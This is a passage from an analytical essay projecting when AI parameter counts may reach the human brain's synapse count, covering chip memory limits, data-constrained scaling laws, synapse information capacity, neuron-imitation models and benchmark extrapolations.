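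This calculation concerned hardware and assumed nothing about training time. Even at 75% of their maximum speed, 4,096 H100 GPUs would need about 6,200 years to train a compute-optimal dense model with 100 trillion parameters. It is therefore much easier to get enough memory to hold a model during training than enough compute to train it well.

### Why fast memory limits the size of a model in use

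Users expect quick replies, so memory speed matters more when a company runs a model than when it trains one. In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, used this constraint to project the size of the largest models for each year up to 2031.

The parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The chips serve many users at once, and those users' tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the chips read almost the whole model each time they produce the next tokens.

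Chips in the same server or rack can exchange data fast enough for a company to divide a layer's experts among them. Nesov assumes that all of a layer's experts must stay within one such group of chips. The company can place different layers in different groups, but each token then has to pass through all the groups in turn.

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each user. Assuming that a model produces three tokens on each pass by guessing several ahead, a pass can take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. Half the memory holds parameters. The other half holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text that the model has already processed. If reading all of one group's memory takes *t* milliseconds, a pass through *n* groups takes about

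*n* × *t*/2 + *t*/2 milliseconds.

The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to read the cache. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips takes 36 milliseconds to read its memory, so a model on one rack just meets the target, and a model spread over two would be too slow. A rack of the next generation, Rubin, takes about 13 milliseconds, so a model can span four racks.

Nesov also assumes that each parameter takes up half a byte. Half of a group's memory can then hold as many parameters as the whole group has bytes, and the largest possible model has

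parameters = number of groups × bytes of memory per group.

| Year | Group of chips | Memory per group | Groups | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 terabytes | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 terabytes | 1 | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 terabytes | 4 | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 110 terabytes | 4 | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | Feynman, eight linked Kyber racks | 590 terabytes | 3 | 1,700 trillion |
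| 2030 | Improved Feynman, eight linked Kyber racks | 740 terabytes | 4 | 2,900 trillion |

Kyber is a planned Nvidia rack with four times as many processor dies as a GB300 rack. Feynman is the chip generation after Rubin, and its specifications here are Nesov's guesses.

### From 10 trillion parameters to 1,400 trillion

Memory sets a maximum model size, but a developer also needs enough compute to train a model that large. Nesov assumes training runs of three months at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. For 2026, about 200,000 H100 chips give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

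The next step converts compute into active parameters. Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, based on Meta's experiments for Llama 3. Multiplying by three for a sparsity of 8 and by six for a sparsity of 30 gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. With a sparsity of 8,

active parameters = √(compute / (6 × tokens per active parameter))

= √(1.3 × 10²⁷ / 720) ≈ 1.3 trillion,

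and the total is about 10 trillion. This is the source of the hardware-based guess about Claude Mythos 5.

For 2028, Nesov assumes 3 gigawatts of chips and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Kyber racks would have enough memory for a sparsity of 30, so the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters, which would need 900 trillion training tokens. But Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, perhaps half of them text, so the data fall short by a factor of 4.5. Nesov splits this factor equally between a larger model and repeated data, so the model has √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times as many active parameters and trains on the data 2.1 times. That makes 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

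| Year | Training compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 |
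| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

The projection passes 100 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2031. The eightfold jump in total size from 2027 to 2028 comes mostly from raising the sparsity from 8 to 30. With a sparsity of 8, the same method gives only about 75 trillion parameters in 2028.

The shortage of data makes the projected models larger. With unlimited data, Nesov's method would give about 110 trillion parameters in 2028 and 370 trillion in 2031. The projection reaches 1,000 trillion only because it uses extra parameters to make up for part of the missing text. It splits the shortfall equally between extra parameters and repeated data, which is one of its weakest assumptions because Nesov based it on a loose reading of research into repeated data.

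### What such models would cost to run

At two operations per active parameter per token, a million input tokens for the 2028 model take

2 × (7.9 × 10¹²) × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Nesov expects a Rubin Ultra die to do this in 0.84 hours at $2.97 an hour, or about $2.50. Output costs more because the chips must read the key-value cache for every few tokens. The cache should grow only with the square root of the active parameters, so output costs rise more slowly than model size.

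| Model | Cost per million tokens, input / output | Price with a 70% gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, 10 trillion parameters | $0.79 / $12.50 | not applicable |
| 2028, 240 trillion parameters | $2.50 / $46 | $14 / $70 |
| 2031, 1,400 trillion parameters | $12.30 / $67 | $30 / $150 |

Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5, so by this estimate a brain-scale model in 2028 would cost customers only 40% more. Erdil's figure for a version of GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters was $3,000 per million output tokens, but it assumed 2024 chips and many more active parameters. Nesov's prices are still very uncertain. Nesov's earlier estimate for the same model was $33 and $165, more than twice as high.

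### Objections to the projection

Commenters on Nesov's work questioned the amount of data, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the sparsity. Combining the steps above makes it possible to see how much the first two matter. If *C* is training compute, *r* the best number of tokens per active parameter and *U* the number of different tokens available, then whenever data are short,

active parameters = (*C* / 6)^¾ / (*r*^¼ × *U*^½).

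One commenter pointed out that companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens if they include images, video and code from their users. Four times as much data would halve the size of the 2028 model to about 120 trillion parameters, which is still brain-scale. Another commenter preferred a newer scaling law, Farseer, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. The formula uses the fourth root of that ratio, so a fourfold increase in the ratio would make the model only 30% smaller.

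Sparsity has a more direct effect, since halving it roughly halves the total parameter count. Some commenters expected developers to choose even sparser models. Nesov replied that sparse models need more data for each active parameter, so extra sparsity helps less when data are scarce. Nesov thinks the Chinese open-weight models are so sparse because their developers lack the compute for more active parameters.

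The memory limit also depends on Nesov's assumption that a model's experts have to stay within one group. DeepSeek has spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 over many servers. If the largest models can do the same without becoming slow or expensive, which Nesov doubts, the limits for every year are too low.

The 2028 date depends most on Nvidia's Kyber rack. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis attributed a delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board in the rack. Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed (Levi Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Companies need time to install new racks in large numbers, so if Kyber is released in 2028, they probably won't use it for the largest models until 2029. Nesov expects alternatives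 to be available by the end of 2028, including a group of Google chips with 295 terabytes of memory, which could hold a 240-trillion-parameter model.

A shortage of memory chips could have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions designs with as little as 192 gigabytes, while Nesov's figure for a Kyber rack implies 768 gigabytes per four-die package. A rack with a quarter of the expected memory would lower the 2028 limit from 442 trillion parameters to about 110 trillion.

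### How much does repeated text help?

Nesov's models for 2028 onwards train for two to four epochs, or passes through the same data. Repeating the data reduces the amount of distinct text needed but increases the risk of overfitting.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. With *N* parameters, *U* different tokens and *R* passes,

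loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / (*UR*)^β + *P* × (*R* − 1)^δ × (*N* / *U*^γ)^κ.

The first three terms treat every repeated token as new. The last term is the penalty, which is zero for a single pass, rises with more passes or a larger model, and falls with more data. The researchers estimated the constants from hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens.

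They then tested the equation's advice. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained the model that each of three laws recommended. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| An earlier law in which repeats gradually lose value | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
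| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best of these models has 4.4 parameters per unique token, 88 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for new text. According to the equation, high levels of compute are better spent on larger models and fewer passes over the data, so the best model size keeps growing as compute increases, even though the dataset does not.

Weight decay reduces the penalty. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. Raising it to ten times its usual strength reduced the penalty's coefficient by about 70%. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best recommended model with strong weight decay had half as many parameters as the one with standard weight decay. It also trained for twice as many passes and had a lower perplexity. Lovelace and colleagues said they could not confirm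 that their exponents hold for today's largest models.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a limit to how far models can grow on a fixed dataset. They measured a repeated token's value by the amount of new text that would have improved the model equally. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones on average by about five passes.

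They predicted the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes for a dataset of 500 million tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes for 1 billion tokens. Beyond those points, either a larger model or more passes would make the model's predictions worse. All their experiments used the same training recipe, and they acknowledged that stronger regularization (methods such as weight decay) could change the result.

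Their limit may still allow very large models. Both predictions amount to about 0.3 parameters per token. At that ratio, Nesov's 200 trillion tokens would support a dense model with about 60 trillion parameters. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates their results to 200,000 times as much data. Still, it suggests that a fixed supply of text does not by itself keep models far below brain scale.

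### Q Labs' quadrillion-parameter extrapolation

Researchers at Q Labs went further by adjusting the weight decay for every combination of model size, data and passes. They also used ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe a scaling law that takes Lovelace and colleagues' equation and subtracts a term for the benefit of an ensemble with *M* members:

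*F* / (*N*^ν × *U*^ε × *R*^ρ) × (1 − 1/*M*)^μ.

This term is zero for a single network and approaches a maximum as the ensemble grows. If μ were 1, two networks would give half of the maximum and ten would give 90%. Some members come from separate training runs, while others are snapshots of one network taken during a single run. Snapshots need no extra training, and an earlier Q Labs paper, *q0* (2026), describes how to make them different enough to be useful.

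Under Vegesna and colleagues' new law, the best number of parameters for a fixed dataset keeps rising with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would limit a model trained on 5 trillion tokens to 250 billion parameters. With the same data and 10²⁹ FLOP, the best number under the new law is roughly 1,750 trillion, about 7,000 times as many.

The 1,750 trillion parameters are the total across the ensemble, not the size of a single network. This distinction affects whether the system would fulfil a forecast of a brain-scale model, as it did for the proposal to combine 1,400 copies of Llama 2. It also affects how much compute the system needs to run, because every member has to process every token.

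The extrapolation goes far beyond the published experiments. One published example fits the weight-decay rule to models trained on 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. Lovelace and colleagues checked their training settings at 16 times the compute they had used for fitting, and the loss was within 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the best they could find. That is good evidence that the settings would work in somewhat larger experiments, but their largest tests used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 10²⁹ is more than 3 billion times that.

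Other recent work supports ensembles and suggests that enlarging a single network brings only small gains. In experiments on 100 million tokens, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that four networks together had a loss about 0.15 nats lower than a single network with the same total number of parameters. Making a single network ten times larger reduced the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 5%. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows that, if its fitted laws hold at large scales, there is always a budget beyond which a larger ensemble does better than a smaller one. Developers with very large budgets might therefore prefer several networks to one brain-scale network.

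### Tokens per synapse

Vegesna and colleagues chose such large models partly because of a comparison with people. They estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens and has about 100 trillion synapses, each of which they count as one parameter. That is one token for every 500,000 parameters, or 10 million times less data per parameter than the 20 tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

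Matching the human ratio on 30 trillion tokens would take

30 × 10¹² × 500,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ parameters,

or 15 million trillion. Vegesna and colleagues conclude that today's networks are too small by seven orders of magnitude, and that closing this gap might help AI learn from as little data as people do.

The comparison shows that a system with far more adjustable connections than training tokens can learn language, but not that people learn efficiently because of their number of connections. It counts only words, although children also learn from what they see, hear and do, and it leaves out whatever evolution has built into the brain. Even under Vegesna and colleagues' own law, the recommended ratio at 10²⁹ FLOP is about 350 parameters per token, roughly 1/1,400 of the human ratio.

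### What could delay a 100-trillion-parameter model?

The supply of chips may not keep up with the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The leading companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a company that started with 12.5% and grew fivefold a year would need all the world's AI compute after about three years. It is therefore plausible that fivefold growth could last until early 2028, the date for the sparse model, but much less plausible that it could last until 2031, the date for the dense model.

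Money is a smaller obstacle for sparse models. At Nesov's rental price of $15.6 billion a year per gigawatt of chips, the 2028 training run would cost about $12 billion and the 2031 run about $43 billion, excluding experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would cost more than $230 billion to train, even on the chips Nesov expects to be used for the 2031 model.

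Developers may also get the abilities they want from smaller models. Erdil notes that Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3 than Llama 2, yet both had versions with 70 billion parameters. Better training methods can also let a small model predict text as well as a larger one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI has less need for a brain-scale model if better methods account for most of the faster fall, but it may already be moving towards one if the main cause is larger models.

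Companies could also slow down deliberately. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss, a model's loss before any further training, as a shared measure for safety standards. They could agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Because larger models usually have a lower loss, such a limit would indirectly discourage growth in parameter counts.

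Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If only pretraining loss were limited, developers could keep making their models more capable through reinforcement learning and would have little reason to make them larger.

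## Is one synapse worth one parameter?

The dates given so far are based on counting one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. Depending on the measurements used, a synapse can store about twice or about half as much information as a parameter. Researchers have also measured how many parameters it takes to imitate a single neuron. The first attempt used thousands of parameters per synapse, but a later one used about six.

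### How much information a synapse stores

Something with *n* distinguishable states can store up to log₂(*n*) bits. A switch that is on or off stores one bit, and a dial with 26 settings stores 4.7.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer et al., 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. The study used electron microscope images from three adult rats of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Many synapses there are on spines, small bulges on a neuron's receiving branches (dendrites), and stronger synapses have larger spine heads.

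In 20 cases, the same axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in each pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Excluding three pairs from an unusual triple synapse, the typical standard deviation within a pair was only 8.3% of the pair's average volume.

Spine heads in the sample varied 60-fold in volume. The researchers counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which requires each size to be about 17% larger than the one before. The number of sizes is therefore

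log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26,

and log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

Bartol and colleagues regard 4.7 bits as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines may account for some of the differences within pairs. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used another method and obtained a lower figure, 2.7 to 2.8 bits, for the rat hippocampus. Its results for different groups of mammalian spines ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes.

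A receiving neuron cannot get all this information from one signal, because a synapse often releases no transmitter when a signal arrives. If the probability of release is *p*, averaging out the randomness to within 8.3% takes (1 − *p*) / (*p* × 0.083²) signals. For a synapse that releases transmitter 10% of the time, that is about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one signal per second.

### How much information a parameter stores

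Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers chose these details at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth city chosen from a list of 200, for example, carries log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. Together, the details come to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

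The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of somewhat under 4 million people. Dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as mixtures of experts with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time. This is further evidence for using total parameters in comparisons with the brain.

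*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used strings of random tokens instead. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the amount it memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, and the average for GPT-style models was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

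The measured number of bits stored per parameter depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers to memorise random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

### Why the similar figures are weak evidence

A brain with 100 trillion synapses storing 4.7 bits each would hold 470 trillion bits. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need 130 to 235 trillion parameters to store as much, or 1.3 to 2.4 per synapse. If each synapse stored 1.9 bits, the lowest of the spine measurements, the network would need 0.5 to 1 parameters per synapse.

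These ratios are close to one, but they compare different quantities. Bartol and colleagues estimated how many sizes a synapse can have, while the language-model studies measured how much information a whole network could reproduce. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from a synapse and what a network can safely retrieve. In the model networks of *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, the retrievable information per synapse falls as the number of synapses grows.

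Measuring synapses and parameters the same way gives fewer parameters per synapse. A 16-bit parameter has 65,536 possible values, so a synapse's 4.7 bits are about 0.3 of a parameter. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites models of associative memory that store slightly less than 1 bit of retrievable information per synapse. That is about 0.3 to 0.5 of what a parameter stores in the tests by Morris and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li.

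All these measurements also come from small samples or small models. The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain, and Kimi K3 has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the 6.9-million-parameter model.

### What a count of synapses leaves out

Besides its strength, a synapse may store information in its location. If a neuron can form a new synapse with any of 1,000 others, which one it connects to can encode up to log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, about twice as much as Bartol and colleagues found in the synapse's size. A dense layer of an artificial network connects every neuron to everything in the layer before it, so it can represent a missing connection only with a weight of zero. To represent any possible wiring, it would need a parameter for every possible connection, including those absent from the brain.

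Synapses also form and disappear throughout life, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Synapses change strength on several timescales, some very short. A language model instead keeps temporary information in its key-value cache, which a parameter count does not include.

Neurons also communicate without ordinary synapses. They release neuromodulators, chemicals that affect whole groups of neurons, and electrical junctions connect some cells directly. Glia may help process information too. These mechanisms may be essential to how the brain works without adding much to the number of parameters needed to match it. A neuron in the cortex has roughly 10,000 synapses, so even 100 other adjustable properties per neuron would raise the total by only 1%.

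### What may make the count too high

Some synapses duplicate others. In Bartol and colleagues' pairs, the second synapse was almost the same size as the first, so its size added little information. In other circuits, synapse strengths can vary widely with little effect on the output. Carlsmith describes a group of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and related animals. In computer models of this circuit, very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm.

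Many of the brain's synapses process sensory input, control muscles or regulate the body, and a language model does not need to do most of this. Someone who thinks that only a tenth of the brain's synapses are relevant to a language model could use 0.1 parameters per synapse.

The cerebellum, which helps control movement, has fewer synapses than its number of neurons suggests. If each of its roughly 70 billion granule cells receives about five synapses, they have 0.35 trillion in total. About 15 million Purkinje cells with up to 200,000 synapses each would add at most 3 trillion. This rough count omits other cell types, but it is only about 3% of a whole-brain total of 100 trillion.

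### Shared, unnecessary and low-precision weights

One parameter can set the strength of several connections. LeNet-5 reuses its filters across an image, so it has nearly six connections per parameter. A transformer likewise applies the same weights to every token in a passage. The brain has no known way to copy a synapse's strength to thousands of other synapses at once, so it may need many synapses to do what a network does with one parameter.

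Developers can often prune a trained network, removing many of its weights with little loss of accuracy. The brain also loses synapses during childhood. In both networks and brains, a count taken before pruning therefore includes connections that contribute little.

Precision affects how much each parameter can store. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the precision of trained models to 8 bits per parameter, the models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but at 4 bits this fell to 0.7. Morris and colleagues found that doubling precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore differ nearly threefold in how much they store, depending on their precision.

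### Imitating a single neuron

Unlike an artificial neuron, a biological one can also process signals in its dendrites. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate one biological neuron.

They used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, with 1,278 inputs. The network received a record of the signals at every input, millisecond by millisecond, and had to predict the neuron's voltage and when it would fire. Ordinary networks failed. The researchers succeeded with a convolutional network that applied its filters across time and had seven layers of 128 channels. Carlsmith's figures, in which each filter covers 35 time steps, imply that it had

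(1,278 × 35 × 128) + (6 × 128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9.2 million weights,

or about 7,200 per input.

The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. In 99.1% of comparisons between a millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it did not, the network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that respond to the local voltage and therefore to activity at neighbouring synapses. Without them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. A single hidden unit was enough for a much simpler simulated neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

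Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design did not suit the task. They built a model with internal memory that fades over time, as a neuron's voltage does. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs, like a branch of a dendrite. Both reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as sufficient for predicting when the neuron fires:

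| Network | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' convolutional network | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 6 |

The original network was more than a thousand times larger than necessary. Even six parameters per synapse may be too many for a whole brain. Only 1,278 of Branch-ELM's 8,000 parameters are weights for individual inputs, and most of the others describe how the neuron combines those inputs. If neurons of the same type combine their inputs in the same way, a brain-sized network could share one set of these other parameters among all neurons of that type, which would bring the ratio close to one parameter per synapse.

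Imitating a neuron exactly may also be harder than doing its useful work, because the brain may not depend on the exact millisecond at which a neuron fires. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, but this does not mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which a real neuron is trained to do a task such as recognising handwritten digits.

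The simulated neuron could also be too simple. It leaves out learning, and researchers cannot yet record all of a living neuron's inputs at once to check the simulation's predictions.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI could do the tasks people do. The report estimates how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, using four kinds of evidence: the brain's mechanisms, artificial systems that do the work of one part of it, its energy use and its internal communication. Carlsmith relied most on the mechanisms, with the calculation

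10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal

= 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The signal rate is low because firing uses a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 signals per second from each neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. The low figure of 1 FLOP assumes that a signal simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects, such as changes in the synapse's response over time. Carlsmith expected the same range to cover processing in the dendrites, learning and other kinds of signalling, though some of the experts he consulted were more doubtful.

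Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10%. Using Beniaguev and colleagues' original network for each of 100 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹. Carlsmith did not treat that as strong evidence for a higher estimate, partly because a smaller network might do the same job, as Spieler and colleagues later showed.

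Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does not imply any particular number of parameters per synapse. FLOP per second measures how fast a system computes, while a parameter count measures how many adjustable numbers it stores, so converting one into the other requires an assumption about how many tokens the model processes per second. At two operations per parameter per token, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would run a dense model with 500 trillion parameters at one token per second, or one with 5 trillion at 100 tokens per second.

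Computers can also seem much closer to the brain when compared by computation than by memory. A chip that does 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second already exceeds Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But storing 100 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 50 terabytes, the memory of about 180 Nvidia GB300 chips.

### How the ratio changes the date

Each tenfold increase in parameters per synapse adds 3.32 doublings. That delays the date by about 27 months if parameter counts double every 8.1 months, as they did between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, or by about 61 months if they double every 18.5 months, the average since GPT-3. The table starts from Kimi K3 and assumes 100 trillion synapses:

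| Parameters per synapse | Parameters needed | Doublings from Kimi K3 | Date at 8.1 months | Date at 18.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 trillion | 1.8 | autumn 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 1 | 100 trillion | 5.2 | early 2030 | mid-2034 |
| 10 | 1,000 trillion | 8.5 | spring 2032 | mid-2039 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 trillion | 15.1 | autumn 2036 | late 2049 |

If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, every date is another 27 or 61 months later. At 0.1 parameters per synapse, 100 trillion synapses correspond to 10 trillion parameters. That is the hardware-based guess for the size of Claude Mythos 5, so a closed model may already be large enough.

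The storage measurements support about 0.3 to 2.4 parameters per synapse, and Branch-ELM supports about 6 or fewer. One parameter per synapse is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, although wiring could raise it and redundancy could lower it. The case for 1,000 rested mainly on the original network that imitated a neuron, and is much weaker now that a far smaller network can do the same.

A ratio of 1,000 parameters per synapse would also make the trend much harder to sustain, because a compute-optimal model a thousand times larger needs a million times as much training compute. Even with a sparsity of 30, training compute would have to keep growing fivefold a year until about 2036, and the supply of chips would probably limit that growth long before then.

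## Does matching the brain's synapse count predict human-level ability?

Larger networks tend to be more capable, but having as many parameters as the brain has synapses does not guarantee human-level ability, and many difficult skills do not require it. People who disagree about the link are often defending different claims. If "parity" means equal numbers of parameters and synapses, the claims are:

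- Parity is sufficient: a network that reaches it will have human-level ability.
- Parity is necessary: no smaller network can have human-level ability.
- Size is correlated with ability: if developers build and train two networks in similar ways, the larger one usually does better.

The ability premise of the extrapolation argument holds only if matching the brain's synapse count is sufficient for human-level ability. Someone who treats the date of that match as the earliest possible date for human-level AI assumes that matching is necessary. Size could be correlated with ability even if matching the count were neither sufficient nor necessary.

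### The case for a link

The human brain is the only system known to have the full range of human abilities, and it has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If a parameter can do what a synapse does, some network with that many parameters would have those abilities too. Nobody has comparable evidence that a much smaller network could have them.

Larger networks have also done better in a predictable way. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the parameters reduced loss by about 5%. Going from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 100 trillion takes just over nine doublings, which would reduce loss by more than a third if the developers had enough data. A forecaster could therefore expect steady progress as networks approach brain scale, and human-level ability near that scale.

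However, the brain shows only that a suitable set of connection strengths exists, not that a training algorithm can find it. A network with 100 trillion random parameters can do nothing useful. BaGuaLu could support a model with 174 trillion parameters, but it was never used to finish training one that large. A brain-scale network might still reach human level after enough training on suitable data, but nobody has tested this, because nobody is known to have trained a language model of that size.

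### Finnveden's benchmark curves

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's test results to estimate how well larger models would perform as their parameter counts approached the brain's synapse count. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on tasks such as translation, factual questions and arithmetic. Finnveden averaged the scores within each of 11 categories and rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score.

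Finnveden plotted these scores against loss, because plotting them against model size would have been misleading. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which gave the small ones far more data per parameter. Finnveden used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to work out how many parameters and tokens a model would need to reach each loss.

Most categories improved at similar, steady rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed near zero in small models and then rose quickly. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves because the data did not show when progress would level off.

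Finnveden thought that scores would more likely than not get close to the maximum once training compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. In the scaling law he used, compute grows as the 1.74th power of model size, so the number of parameters would have to grow by a factor of

100,000^(1/1.74) ≈ 750 to 1,000,000^(1/1.74) ≈ 2,800.

Starting from GPT-3, that gives about 130 to 490 trillion parameters, a range that includes Finnveden's figure of 200 trillion for the brain's synapses. But Finnveden expected that a model with near-perfect scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. The tests provided little evidence about long-term planning or the ability to produce new scientific ideas.

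When Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023, their average scores roughly matched the curves for their training compute. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions and worse on a reading test that involves arithmetic. Yet it almost saturated the four tests for which OpenAI had published comparable scores, and if it has the widely reported 1.8 trillion parameters, it is less than a seventieth of the lowest size in Finnveden's range.

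So the curves were a better guide to how ability depends on loss than on size. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tried similar extrapolations on past models, estimating each model's loss from its size and data. It concluded that extrapolating from compute is a promising way to forecast ability, although scores on individual tasks are harder to predict than average scores.

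### How Cotra used the brain to estimate model size

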